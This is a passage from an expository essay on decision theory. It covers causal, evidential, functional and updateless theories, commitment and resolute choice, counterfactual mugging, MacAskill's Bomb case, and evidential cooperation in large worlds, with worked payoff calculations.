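- **"We will make opposite moves."** If both believe this, each compares 0 for cooperating with 5 for defecting, and defects. They make the same move, so the belief is false.
- **"The other will choose as if our moves were independent."** If both believe this, both defect, and the belief is true.

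Causal decision theory amounts to accepting the last of these. Armstrong's agents instead look for self-confirming linkings and adopt one with any agent that would do the same. They then choose the option with the highest expected utility given that linking, using the coin's ordinary probability.

Suppose each copy in the coupon problem has an independent 50% chance of valuing every coupon at 5 pence more than it pays, perhaps because she likes its colour. The copies are no longer exactly alike, and neither knows whether the other values coupons this way. Armstrong claims that they can still believe they will make the same decision at any price below £2/3, where both buy, or above about 72 pence, where neither does.

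Between those prices, believing that the copies will make the same decision can make them differ. At 70 pence, a fan who assumes that the other copy will match her expects to gain 2.5 pence by buying, while a copy who isn't a fan expects to lose 5 pence on the same assumption. So if only one of them is a fan, she buys and the other refuses, which makes the assumption false. Without the assumption, a fan counts only her own coupon, expects to lose 15 pence and refuses. The other copy also refuses, so they make the same decision, but only because neither assumed they would.

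Two fans lose out here, since buying at 70 pence would have benefited both by their own values. Larger differences cause larger failures. At 60 pence, a copy who serves a common cause buys and one who values the average refuses, so they can't both believe they will make the same choice, even if both follow Armstrong's theory.

When agents differ, several linkings may be self-confirming, and each agent may prefer a different one. The agents then need a fair way to divide the gains, which Armstrong doesn't supply. He therefore offers this part of the theory as a way to secure certain gains and doesn't claim that rationality requires it. Exact copies avoid the problem because they follow the same strategy, so neither can expect to gain at the other's expense.

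### Son of CDT

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can rewrite its own code can commit itself in a very general way. It may expect to meet predictors, copies and copies of copies without knowing the details, so it needs to turn itself into a successor whose decision rule works well with all of them. Decision theorists call this successor "Son of CDT". According to the online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Son of CDT*, the successor behaves as if it controls whatever is logically correlated with its actions, but only if that lies causally downstream of its own creation.

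Suppose a causal agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and then faces Newcomb's problem. Its successor takes one box if the predictor examined the new code, because the rewriting then affected the prediction. The successor takes both boxes if the predictor examined the old code at 6 a.m. and worked out what successor the agent would write, because the rewriting came too late to affect the prediction. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives a more extreme case, in which the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. In that case, even a causal agent that can bind itself perfectly takes both boxes and gets only $1,000.

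Under the same rule, whether copies cooperate depends on whether they descend from the same rewriting. If the split came at 8 a.m., Alice and Bob both carry the new code, and they cooperate. If it came at 6 a.m. and they separately rewrote their own code at 7, neither rewriting affected the other, so their successors defect against each other. Each successor would still cooperate with copies made from it later. Two copies of Alice's successor would therefore cooperate with each other but defect against two copies of Bob's, even if all four ran exactly the same code.

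This seems to be a fair picture of a causal agent's reasoning, but it is informal, and people disagree about several points, including whether the time of day matters. Some say the successor respects correlations formed after 7 a.m. and ignores those formed before. Others reply that causation matters rather than time. A distant agent may decide at noon without being affected by the rewriting, and the successor will treat that decision as fixed. The successor would also respond differently to two predictors who made identical forecasts at noon if one used a new scan and the other used a snapshot taken at 6:59.

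A larger doubt is whether a causal agent would build this successor at all. It would build whichever successor it expects to cause the best results. If it expected someone to reward agents who choose alphabetically, it would write a successor that chooses alphabetically. It might also write one that respects old correlations if other agents would inspect the code and treat such a successor better, since their better treatment would be an effect of the rewriting. I think the usual description is right for problems where others respond only to what the successor will do in that problem, and where they learn of it through the rewriting. It doesn't hold in every world where a causal agent might rewrite itself.

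Schwarz makes a related point with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A transparent box again holds $1,000, but a demon has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take *both* boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so agents who have committed to one-boxing in the ordinary problem get $1,000, while committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. A commenter replied that people often reward those whose character they trust, while such demons are rare. That may well be so, but an agent writing its successor would need evidence for it.

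Being able to bind later choices can even leave an agent who follows causal decision theory with less money. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes two linked bets against a predictor who can foresee an agent's choice but not the result of a coin toss. On his version of causal decision theory, an agent who makes the choices one at a time gets $125. An agent who can settle both at once can rationally settle only on tossing the coin, and expects $75, because the predictor fills the box for such agents only half the time.

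### Gauthier's disposition to cooperate

In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier argued that a self-interested person should become a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with others of the same disposition, even when defecting would give a higher payoff, and defects against everyone else. A "straightforward maximiser" always takes the higher payoff. If people can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 3 each in the standard game, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 against anyone. McClennen explains that constrained maximisers do better because they have better opportunities, rather than because they make better use of them.

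Gauthier also considered people who can read each other only imperfectly. Suppose a share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability *e*, and he exploits her. With the standard payoffs,

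- a constrained maximiser expects *r*(1 + 2*m*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*), and
- a straightforward maximiser expects *r*(1 + 4*e*) + (1 − *r*).

The constrained maximiser does better if *m*/*e* is greater than (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*). Successful recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth are.

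A causal agent who isn't yet a constrained maximiser gains nothing by becoming one after the split. This is true even though exact copies seem ideal for Gauthier's theory, since each can learn the other's disposition by looking at its own. Alice's new disposition would open up an opportunity to cooperate only if Bob could see it, and he can't. Gauthier's argument does give the original a reason to become a constrained maximiser before the split, because both clones would then inherit the disposition.

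Even the original has to know what kind of disposition she is adopting. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two incompatible accounts of it in Gauthier's book. The disposition might be a permanent psychological mechanism, like a hypnotic compulsion, that makes people cooperate whatever they want at the time. It would then bind them, but the cooperation itself would be neither voluntary nor rational. Or the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. If Alice values such cooperation at more than 2 extra units, cooperating with a like-minded Bob is worth more to her than the 5 she could get by defecting. She then cooperates freely, but nothing binds her to do so, and she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

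MacIntosh prefers the second answer. He argues that Gauthier can't avoid the choice by saying that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was worth acquiring. Once the disposition has persuaded the other player to cooperate, Alice would do better to acquire a disposition to defect. Her reason for adopting the first disposition would then be a reason to replace it.

### Rational to become, irrational to do

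Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act against one's own interests, but denied that this makes the acts rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells his example of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill him and his children anyway so that they can't identify the robber's car. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and begs the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's only sensible move is to leave before the police arrive. On Parfit's view, the man acts irrationally under the drug's influence even though it was rational to take it.

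Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, compared this with belief. A false belief may be useful to hold, but that doesn't make it true. Likewise, the original may have excellent reasons to make her clones cooperate without giving Alice any reason to do so. On Parfit's view, securing cooperation therefore requires an actual device, because a clone who is still free and fully rational will see that defecting has a higher payoff.

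This is also the causal theorist's view of the twin case, and it is consistent. But it implies that two fully rational clones will regret being free, because both would have been better off if the original had damaged their ability to reason that morning.

### Sticking to a plan

McClennen tried to avoid the damage. His "resolute" chooser adopts a plan because it is the best one available and then carries it out because it was the plan. On this account, the agent needs no device, only a resolution that she regards as a reason. McClennen denies that this means acting against one's preferences. Alice may prefer the outcome, considered by itself, in which she alone defects, and still prefer to cooperate now that cooperating is her part of a plan. He therefore thought "constrained maximiser" was a misleading name for such a person.

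Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle separates the two most clearly, because its rules exclude commitment devices. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. But if you know that you will have no reason to drink it when the afternoon comes, it is hard to see how you can intend to. Gauthier and McClennen hold that you can form the intention and that drinking the toxin is then rational, because people who deliberate this way do better. Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd.

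Gauthier's later work limits such resolutions. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier held that a rational person drops an intention if she expects that carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never formed it. Without a plan, Alice and Bob would both have defected and got 1 each. If Alice expects Bob to keep to the original's plan, she expects to get 3 by keeping to it too, so the test allows her to cooperate. If she learns that he has abandoned the plan, cooperating would leave her with 0, so under this test she should abandon it too.

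If resolutions of this kind are rational, commitment devices may be a waste of money. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that rational agents might then need them only to make up for irrational lapses. But we still need to explain why an earlier decision should count for anything later. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro answered that a genuine decision removes the other options, leaving nothing to choose. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, objects that this would make weakness of will impossible. He thinks a past decision should guide us when we have reason to distrust our later judgement.

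Verbeek gives the example of Ulysses, who decides to go home to dinner but expects to change his mind when his friends call him into a bar. Ulysses should stick to his decision because, with the bar in front of him, he may misjudge the evening's value. Verbeek contrasts him with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys don't. Mark shouldn't commit himself to avoiding girls for life, because he has no reason to think his later preferences will be mistaken.

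Is Alice like Ulysses or like Mark? When she wakes up caring only about her own money, she hasn't misjudged anything, because Bob's money now benefits someone else. If that is right, Verbeek's argument gives her no reason to keep the original's resolution, and she would need McClennen's stronger claim that a good plan is a reason in itself. Copies who share their original's goal, such as those who buy coupons for charity, are in a better position because they would depart from the plan only if they reasoned differently about how to achieve that goal.

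### Doing without the commitment

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested that a bad result shouldn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. On this view, mutual defection between clones shows how useful a binding device would be, and doesn't count against causal decision theory.

Meacham rejects this because an agent with a binding device has extra options and so faces a different problem. If Alice would have done well with such a device, that only shows she would have done well in some other situation. He accepts that a theory isn't at fault if no theory could do better without binding, but he thinks some theories can.

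His own example is cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to find the complete strategy that was best by its initial beliefs and goals, and to do whatever that strategy prescribes for its present situation. In symbols, the value of a strategy *S* is

Σ_w *c*₀(*w* : *S*) · *u*₀(*w*),

where *u*₀(*w*) is the initial utility of a possible world *w* and *c*₀(*w* : *S*) is its initial probability on the supposition that the agent follows *S*. This supposition can be causal or evidential. Either way, if *u*₀ is the original's concern for both clones, making both cooperate is worth 3 and making both defect is worth 1, so Alice cooperates.

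Meacham also gives a version that keeps the initial beliefs but uses the agent's current goals. Under that version, Alice and Bob defect if they can tell themselves apart, because each then most prefers the strategy in which only the other cooperates, as in the red and blue rooms.

Cohesive decision theory requires no commitment device, willpower or earlier resolution, which Meacham says distinguishes it from Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals. It can therefore be a bad guide for weak-willed agents. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going.

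## Should you act as you would have committed to act, if you never did?

Few agents get the chance to commit themselves before they face a predictor or are copied. Under updateless decision theory, as under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which copy it is or what situation it is in, whether or not anyone ever committed to that policy.

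Supporters of the theory want an agent's later choices to agree with its plans. LessWrong compares agents who follow other theories to people who discount the future steeply. Such a person may find $100 in one week as good as $200 in two weeks, yet much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. By the time the year is nearly up, she has lost that preference, even though the payments are the same and she has learned nothing new. By contrast, an agent who drops a plan after seeing how a coin landed has learned something that seems relevant. People often change their plans because of what they learn, and the updateless theorist has to show that doing so is sometimes a mistake.

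### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega, LessWrong's usual name for an honest and nearly infallible predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of the game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

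Before the toss, the two policies had these values:

- Pay when asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse: $0

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is fallible. If its prediction is right with probability *q*, paying has an expected value of 5,000*q* − 50 and refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − *q*), so paying is better whenever *q* is above 0.505.

Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so a causal agent refuses. An evidential agent also refuses. Its payment would be good evidence that Omega would have rewarded it after heads, but it already knows that the coin landed tails. An updateless agent pays. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same three verdicts.

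An agent who had known about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused. Nesov rules this out, and he also makes the coin deterministic, so the agent can't reason that another version of itself is collecting the $10,000 in a parallel universe.

One commenter argued for paying because if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when asked. Another objected that the odds were no longer even by the time Omega spoke. A third offered a more ordinary case, in which your neighbour Bob spends $100 on your behalf while you are out, buying one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, and loses. Readers were willing to repay him, but some pointed out that Bob will still be your neighbour tomorrow and that you want people to do you such favours. Neither reason applies to paying Omega.

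LessWrong contributors later discussed a symmetric version, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who pay get $9,900 for certain, and people who refuse get nothing. A causal agent still refuses, but an evidential agent can pay, because its payment is evidence of what it would have done after the other result. The symmetric version is therefore a problem for causal reasoning, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay in Nesov's original, where the person who pays can no longer get the $10,000.

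### Two copies and one button

A variant replaces the coin with two copies. A machine copies you and assigns the numbers 1 and 2 at random. An account holds $100 for copy 2. Copy 1 can press a button to receive $10, but this destroys the $100. Copy 2 has no button. You see that your number is 1.

Before you looked, you were equally likely to be either copy. A policy of not pressing the button was worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = $50 to you, and a policy of pressing it was worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = $5. Now that you know your number, pressing gets you $10 and not pressing gets you nothing.

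| | Each copy wants money for itself | Both copies want the largest total |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal agent** | Presses | Leaves the button alone |
| **Evidential agent** | Presses | Leaves the button alone |
| **Updateless agent** | Leaves the button alone | Leaves the button alone |

The selfish evidential agent presses because copy 2 has no choice to make, so copy 1's act isn't evidence of anything copy 2 will do. If the copies share a utility function, all three agents compare totals of $100 and $10. Knowing its number doesn't change what copy 1 wants, so it has no reason to ignore that knowledge.

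A shared utility function doesn't help with counterfactual mugging, though. Suppose you give all your money to a charity. If you pay Omega, the charity loses $100 and gets nothing in return. Sharing a goal removes the conflict between two copies who both exist, but here the conflict is between the actual outcome and one that didn't happen.

As in the red and blue rooms, the selfish updateless agent also has to rank the policies without favouring the copy it turned out to be. If copy 1 counts only its own money, it still presses. Whoever writes the agent's utility function therefore has to decide in advance how much weight to give each copy.

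### Two questions that are easy to merge

Suppose copy 2 has a button too, so that each copy can take $10 for itself by destroying the other's $100. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish causal agent still presses, but an evidential agent now doesn't press if it thinks the other copy will match its move with a probability above 0.55. The evidential agent knows which copy it is as well as it did before, so its choice changes only because its act is now evidence about the other copy's choice.

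Arguments about copies often confuse two questions. One is whether to judge an act by its effects or by what it is evidence for. The other is whether to use everything one has learned when choosing. An agent can combine either answer to the first with either answer to the second. In the table below, the "twin" is an identical program that someone else happened to write. The two programs play the standard prisoner's dilemma, and each aims only to get money for itself.

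| | Judges by effects | Judges by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses all it has learned** | Defects against the twin, refuses Omega | Cooperates with the twin, refuses Omega |
| **Judges from before it learned anything** | Defects against the twin, pays Omega | Cooperates with the twin, pays Omega |

The agent in the lower left pays because a policy adopted before Omega made its prediction would have affected that prediction. It defects against the twin because no policy of its own could ever have affected a program that someone else wrote.

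The version of functional decision theory that compares whole plans belongs in the bottom row, with its own answer to the first question. So an argument that exact copies with the same information should cooperate supports the right-hand column or functional decision theory, but not setting knowledge aside.

### A bomb in plain sight

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in a leading philosophy journal, argues that functional decision theory handles counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill replies to an earlier paper by Yudkowsky and Soares with a case he calls Bomb.

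Suppose you must take one of two open boxes. If you take Left, a bomb inside it will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, predicted your choice by running a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted you would take Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

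Causal and evidential agents both pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a functional agent takes Left and burns. If its procedure were to output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, the predictor would have left the box empty, and the agent would have saved $100.

An updateless agent gets the same answer by comparing the two policies. Taking Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ risk of burning to death, and taking Right costs $100 almost every time. Left is better unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶.

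MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act that brings you the most if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring you. Paying Omega also violates it, because you know how the coin landed and what each answer will cost. Accepting the principle therefore already means rejecting updatelessness, and Bomb mainly increases the loss from $100 to your life.

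It also isolates the point in dispute, which is whether to set the note aside when choosing. If the boxes were closed and there were no note, an evidential agent would also take Left, since doing so would be overwhelming evidence that the box was empty. After reading the note, only agents who set it aside still take Left.

Schwarz makes a similar complaint about a case where giving in costs little. A blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Functional agents refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane, since you can no longer avoid the threat. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Once threatened, an agent does far better by paying, but an agent known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because she meets fewer blackmailers.

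### Replies to the Bomb case

Some defenders compare the agent to a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. If a trillion trillion agents all took Left, about one would die and the rest would save $100 each. But a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent facing the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. The case also doesn't include the other agents, whose savings might have made up for the death.

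Another reply is that someone who takes Left will almost never find a bomb there. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues this in defense of functional theory, starting from the assumption that the agent and the predictor compute the same function. This is true, and it explains why the policy looked good beforehand. But MacAskill asks what to do in the one case where the bomb is there, and pointing out that the case is unlikely doesn't help an agent who is already in it.

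A more interesting reply is that you might be the simulation, as in Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem. A real Left-taker would see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases, while a simulated one might see a bomb every time. A Left-taker who sees a bomb should therefore be almost certain that she is simulated, in which case taking Left will save the real person $100. This reply works only if the simulation has experiences like yours, including seeing a bomb. The objector can avoid it by supposing that the predictor uses an equally reliable method other than simulation.

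In real life, you would also have good reason to doubt the story about the predictor. If you saw an event with odds of a trillion trillion to one, it would be sensible to suspect that the stated odds were wrong and take Right, but that changes the example.

Any reason these replies give the agent to take Left depends on the earlier point of view. Defenders have to hold that she should follow that point of view even when she can see that doing so will kill her. This is a very serious objection to the theory, though it doesn't show that the theory contradicts itself.

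### Commitment theory

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (about July 2026) offers a way to act as you would have committed to act without claiming that doing so is rational. Everyone agrees that an agent should bind itself in advance to refuse blackmail if it can. Schmied suggests making one general resolution now, "the great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Commitment theory would then study which irrational choices we should make our future selves carry out, leaving decision theory to study which choices are rational.

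Schmied's most favorable example is Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in a desert, and Omega will drive you to the city only if it predicts that you will pay it $1,000 once you get there. Once you are safely there, paying gains you nothing, but people who would refuse to pay never reach the city. Someone who has made the great commitment pays, even though she thinks it is irrational, because breaking the commitment would feel like betraying her past self.

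She also takes Left in Schmied's version of Bomb, where the alternative is several hours of cleaning up glitter. She weeps, reaches for the other box, and finds that she can't take it. Her behaviour is easier to understand from this story than from talk of what her procedure might have returned. Schmied notes that whether real people could keep such a commitment when it would kill them is an empirical question.

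This concedes MacAskill's objection that taking Left is the wrong choice, since Schmied's agent agrees that it is irrational. MacAskill had already complained that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether they are judging acts, agents or ways of deciding. A rule can be the best one to adopt even if some acts it requires are bad, as Parfit said of the man who takes the drug. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same distinction in the exchange headed *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, arguing that decision theories are about which choices are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. One reader there called this winning by definition.

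Wei Dai replied to the LessWrong version of Schmied's post that the concession was too large. He argued that before we accept that we ought to make our future selves irrational, we should rule out a better account of rationality, on which we should do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. Schmied doesn't hold commitment theory as a final view, and expects that a full defence of taking Left would have to settle metaphysical questions, such as whether worlds that seem not to be real should count.

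Another problem with the proposal is that the value of the great commitment, which Schmied calls good by definition, depends on what the agent already knows. If Omega will toss a coin tomorrow, committing today to pay after tails has an expected value of $4,950. If the agent knows that yesterday's coin landed tails and that Omega is coming to collect, the same commitment is worth −$100. An agent who commits because of the benefits it now expects will therefore exclude coins it has already seen. To include them, it would already have to judge the commitment by its expected value before it saw them, which is the principle in dispute.

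So commitment theory gives people a good reason to bind themselves today, but not if they first hear of the idea when Omega is already asking for payment.

### Which prior?

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, since its policy can be "take an umbrella if it looks like rain". If what the agent does after an observation has no effect in worlds where it doesn't make that observation, the best policy leads to the same acts as ordinary updating. The acts differ when someone in another world rewards or punishes the agent for what it would do in this one. The best policy then depends on the probabilities the agent started with, which philosophers call its prior.

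A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of No-mega, a second predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*), and refusing is worth $10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33.

Suppose you had put *p* at 0.4, and Omega appears. You know you have not met No-mega, but as an updateless agent you still give it a weight of 0.4, so you refuse. If you had initially put *p* at 0.2, you would have paid. Your answer to Omega therefore depends on how likely you once thought you were to meet No-mega instead.

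Nesov's defenders replied that we have no more reason to expect No-mega than a third being who undoes No-mega's rewards, so such possibilities should roughly cancel out. That may be true of invented predictors that we have no reason to expect, but it need not be true when an agent has real but outdated reasons for expecting one kind of predictor more than another.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT works well in clear problems that the prior makes likely, but "in some senses, does not learn". Open-minded versions let the agent revise some of its probabilities without updating fully. In one version, when the agent thinks of a possibility it had overlooked, it adds that possibility to its prior, with the probability it should have assigned from the start, and then asks which policy would have been best. An agent that had never imagined games like Omega's can add them and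 decide to pay. It still doesn't treat the coin having landed tails as a reason not to pay.

This repair seems necessary, since no real agent begins with every possibility in mind. But the agent then has to separate the possibilities it failed to consider from the facts it has merely learned. It also has to decide, after Omega has asked for the money, what probability it "should" have given to Omega beforehand.

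### How long to think before fixing the policy

Suppose Omega looks up the millionth digit of π instead of tossing a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even it pays $10,000 to those who would have paid if it had been odd. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit can treat odd and even as equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. An agent who works out the digit first finds that it is odd and that paying is worth −$100.

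With a coin, the agent can return to the beliefs it had before it looked. But the digit of π was always odd, and this followed from mathematics the agent already accepted, so the agent could only have been uncertain about it when it had done less thinking. To be updateless about logic, the agent must therefore choose its policy before doing certain calculations.

One proposal splits the agent into two stages. The first has very little computing time and picks a policy for the second to carry out, which can itself be a long calculation. The policy might be "if Omega asks about a digit of π, pay, and for ordinary problems, calculate as long as you need to and act on the result". The second stage can use everything it works out, but only as the policy directs.

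It is hard to decide how long the first stage should last, because the problem has no natural stopping point like the moment before a coin toss. If the stage is too short, the agent's estimates may be so poor that it commits to something terrible. If the stage is too long, the agent will learn the digit before it chooses, and it may also lose out in bargaining with agents who fixed their policies sooner.

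### Truths of logic the agent already knows

The agent might avoid a limited first stage by supposing that the digit is even, although it knows the digit is odd. Functional decision theory already needs such suppositions for the agent's own procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares described the lack of a method for making them as a technical problem. jessicata (2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the problem is also philosophical and may have no solution.

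According to jessicata, there is no correct account of what would follow if a program returned something other than its actual output, so functional decision theory, which depends on such an account, isn't well defined. The argument applies to the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. It doesn't address updateless decision theory or evidential theories that allow uncertainty about a calculation's output.

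MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which program a physical object is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays the same digits as ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines do the same sums if the sign means "positive" there, and different ones if it means "negative". He concludes that whether a predictor runs your procedure depends on how someone chooses to read its outputs. The example is a weaker objection to a theory that needs only a reliable link, because anyone who has compared the two calculators can predict either display from the other, whatever the sign means.

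An evidential agent can use that link as long as it is uncertain what its own procedure will return. If it is updateless about logic, it therefore avoids jessicata's problem, but it then has to decide when to stop thinking.

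## Should you also cooperate with distant agents whose values differ?

If Alice has a reason to cooperate with Bob, it is that he reasons as she does, and this holds even if their values differ. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends this reason to agents so far away that no signal will ever pass between them and us. According to ECL, a person who wants to improve the universe should sometimes promote the goals of distant agents, because doing so is evidence that those agents will promote hers.

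Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued for it roughly as follows:

1. The universe is probably vast, perhaps infinite, and we can neither affect nor observe most of it.
2. It probably contains many agents who think about problems like this one much as we do.
3. Our choice about whether to help other agents' values is therefore evidence about theirs.
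4. Many of these agents want different things from us, and each can sometimes do a lot for the others' values at little cost to its own.
5. So if we help when it is cheap, we should expect more of them to help us, and everyone gains.

Oesterheld models this question with a variant of Hofstadter's letter. Twenty players who think alike each choose between adding $5 to their own account and adding $2 to everyone else's. Each player gets $5 if all keep and $38 if all give.

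A woman who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world with almost none left. She could raise her own utility by 1 by removing a little more, or raise the utility of agents elsewhere by 100 by building a happy society full of art and science. Far away, an art lover might live in a world that already has plenty of art but also a lot of suffering, which she could easily relieve. Each would do better by her own values if both helped than if neither did.

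This works only if each agent cares what happens in the other's world. Alice and Bob each want money in their own wallets, so they would have nothing to offer each other at that distance. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024), an introduction to ECL, assumes that its readers do care. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, guessed that many sceptics don't care much about distant events. Chi agreed that ECL would then matter less to them.

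### Why distance helps

Oesterheld doesn't expect this kind of reasoning to change much in dealings between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choice provides. In one of his examples, you have written "C" on your postcard to Hofstadter when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so an evidential agent crosses out the C. But the postal worker gives every player a similar prediction, which is why nearly all of them defect.

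Each player gains from hearing the prediction, but all of them lose if everyone hears one. An updateless agent avoids this problem by following the policy that looked best before the postal worker spoke. Agents in distant galaxies avoid it even if they aren't updateless, because nobody can tell them what we have done. A civilisation advanced enough to work out our choices by simulating us would be an exception, because it would be in the same position as a player who has heard the prediction.

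### Agents who share your values

A large universe probably also contains agents who reason like you and share your values. If you divert resources to strangers' goals, that is evidence that these agents will too, and each of them then does less for your values. The correlation between your decisions and theirs is therefore a reason not to help strangers, so the case for helping them has to rest on correlation with agents whose values differ from yours.

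Chi and Aldred illustrate this with a model of a million agents, 10,000 of whom (including you) share your values. The other 990,000 have goals you neither like nor dislike. Each agent can keep $1 for its own values, or produce $3 and spread it evenly over the values of all million agents. Your choice raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

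When an agent spreads its $3, your values receive 10,000 of the million shares, or 3 cents. If you keep your dollar, you can expect about 20 more agents who share your values to keep theirs (9,999 × 0.002). If you spread, you can expect those 20 to spread too, along with 990 agents who have other values (990,000 × 0.001). The table shows what your values gain.

| Source | If you keep | If you spread |
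|---|---|---|
| You | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| **Total** | **$21.00** | **$30.33** |

So you should spread, although each agent who shares your values is twice as closely linked to you as each of the others. To find the break-even point, let *a* be your influence on an agent who shares your values and *b* your influence on one who doesn't. Leaving out your own money, which matters little here, keeping is worth 10,000*a* and spreading is worth

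0.03 × (10,000*a* + 990,000*b*) = 300*a* + 29,700*b*.

Spreading is better when 29,700*b* is more than 9,700*a*, or when *b*/*a* is above about 0.33. In the example it is 0.5. If *b* were 0.0005 instead of 0.001, spreading would be worth only about $15.50 and you should keep the dollar.

More generally, if a share *f* of all agents have your values and spreading turns $1 into $*k*, the break-even ratio is

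(1 − *kf*) / (*k*(1 − *f*)).

When few agents share your values, this is close to 1/*k*. If spreading produced $10 instead of $3, your influence on strangers would only have to be about a tenth as strong as your influence on agents who share your values.

Chi and Aldred point out that the absolute size of your influence stops mattering once the population is large enough. If both influences are ten times weaker, a million is only just large enough, because spreading is worth $3.06 and keeping $3.00. If they are twenty times weaker, your own dollar makes keeping worth more than spreading. With ten times as many agents of each kind, you should spread again.

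The conclusion is more sensitive to the ratio. The figure of 0.002 is an average, which a few very close matches can dominate. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 agents who share your values are exact copies of you, certain to choose as you do. Keeping is then worth about $121 and spreading about $33. For spreading to be the better choice, your influence on strangers would have to rise from 0.001 to about 0.004. A universe big enough to contain many helpful strangers may also contain many exact copies of you, in which case the calculation has to include both.

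### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that your choice never makes another agent less likely to match it. But agents with rare values face a different decision from yours. If only one agent has a certain goal, it gets $1 for that goal by keeping its dollar and about a third of a cent by spreading it, because its share of everyone else's money is so small. With the influences in the example, any group with fewer than about a thousand members does better by keeping. A member of such a group who works this out will keep its dollar whatever you do, so your influence on it is zero rather than 0.001. This problem, too, shrinks as the universe grows and even rare values have more supporters.

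The model also gives odd results when your values are common. If more than a third of all agents share them, more than $1 of the $3 goes to your values, so even a causal agent should spread.

In the model, the gain from spreading is always threefold, however varied the agents' values are. Chi and Aldred think the gain would probably grow with diversity, since more varied goals offer more ways to help using few resources. The model also includes no agents who want the opposite of what you want. If it did, part of every $3 would go towards undoing your work.

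### Helping someone who can't help you

In the two-player cases so far, each agent could benefit the other. Oesterheld argues that under ECL you may also have reason to help an agent who can do nothing for you, because your choice may be linked to that of a third agent who can help you. In Chi and Aldred's example, three agents reason very similarly and know it. A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A.

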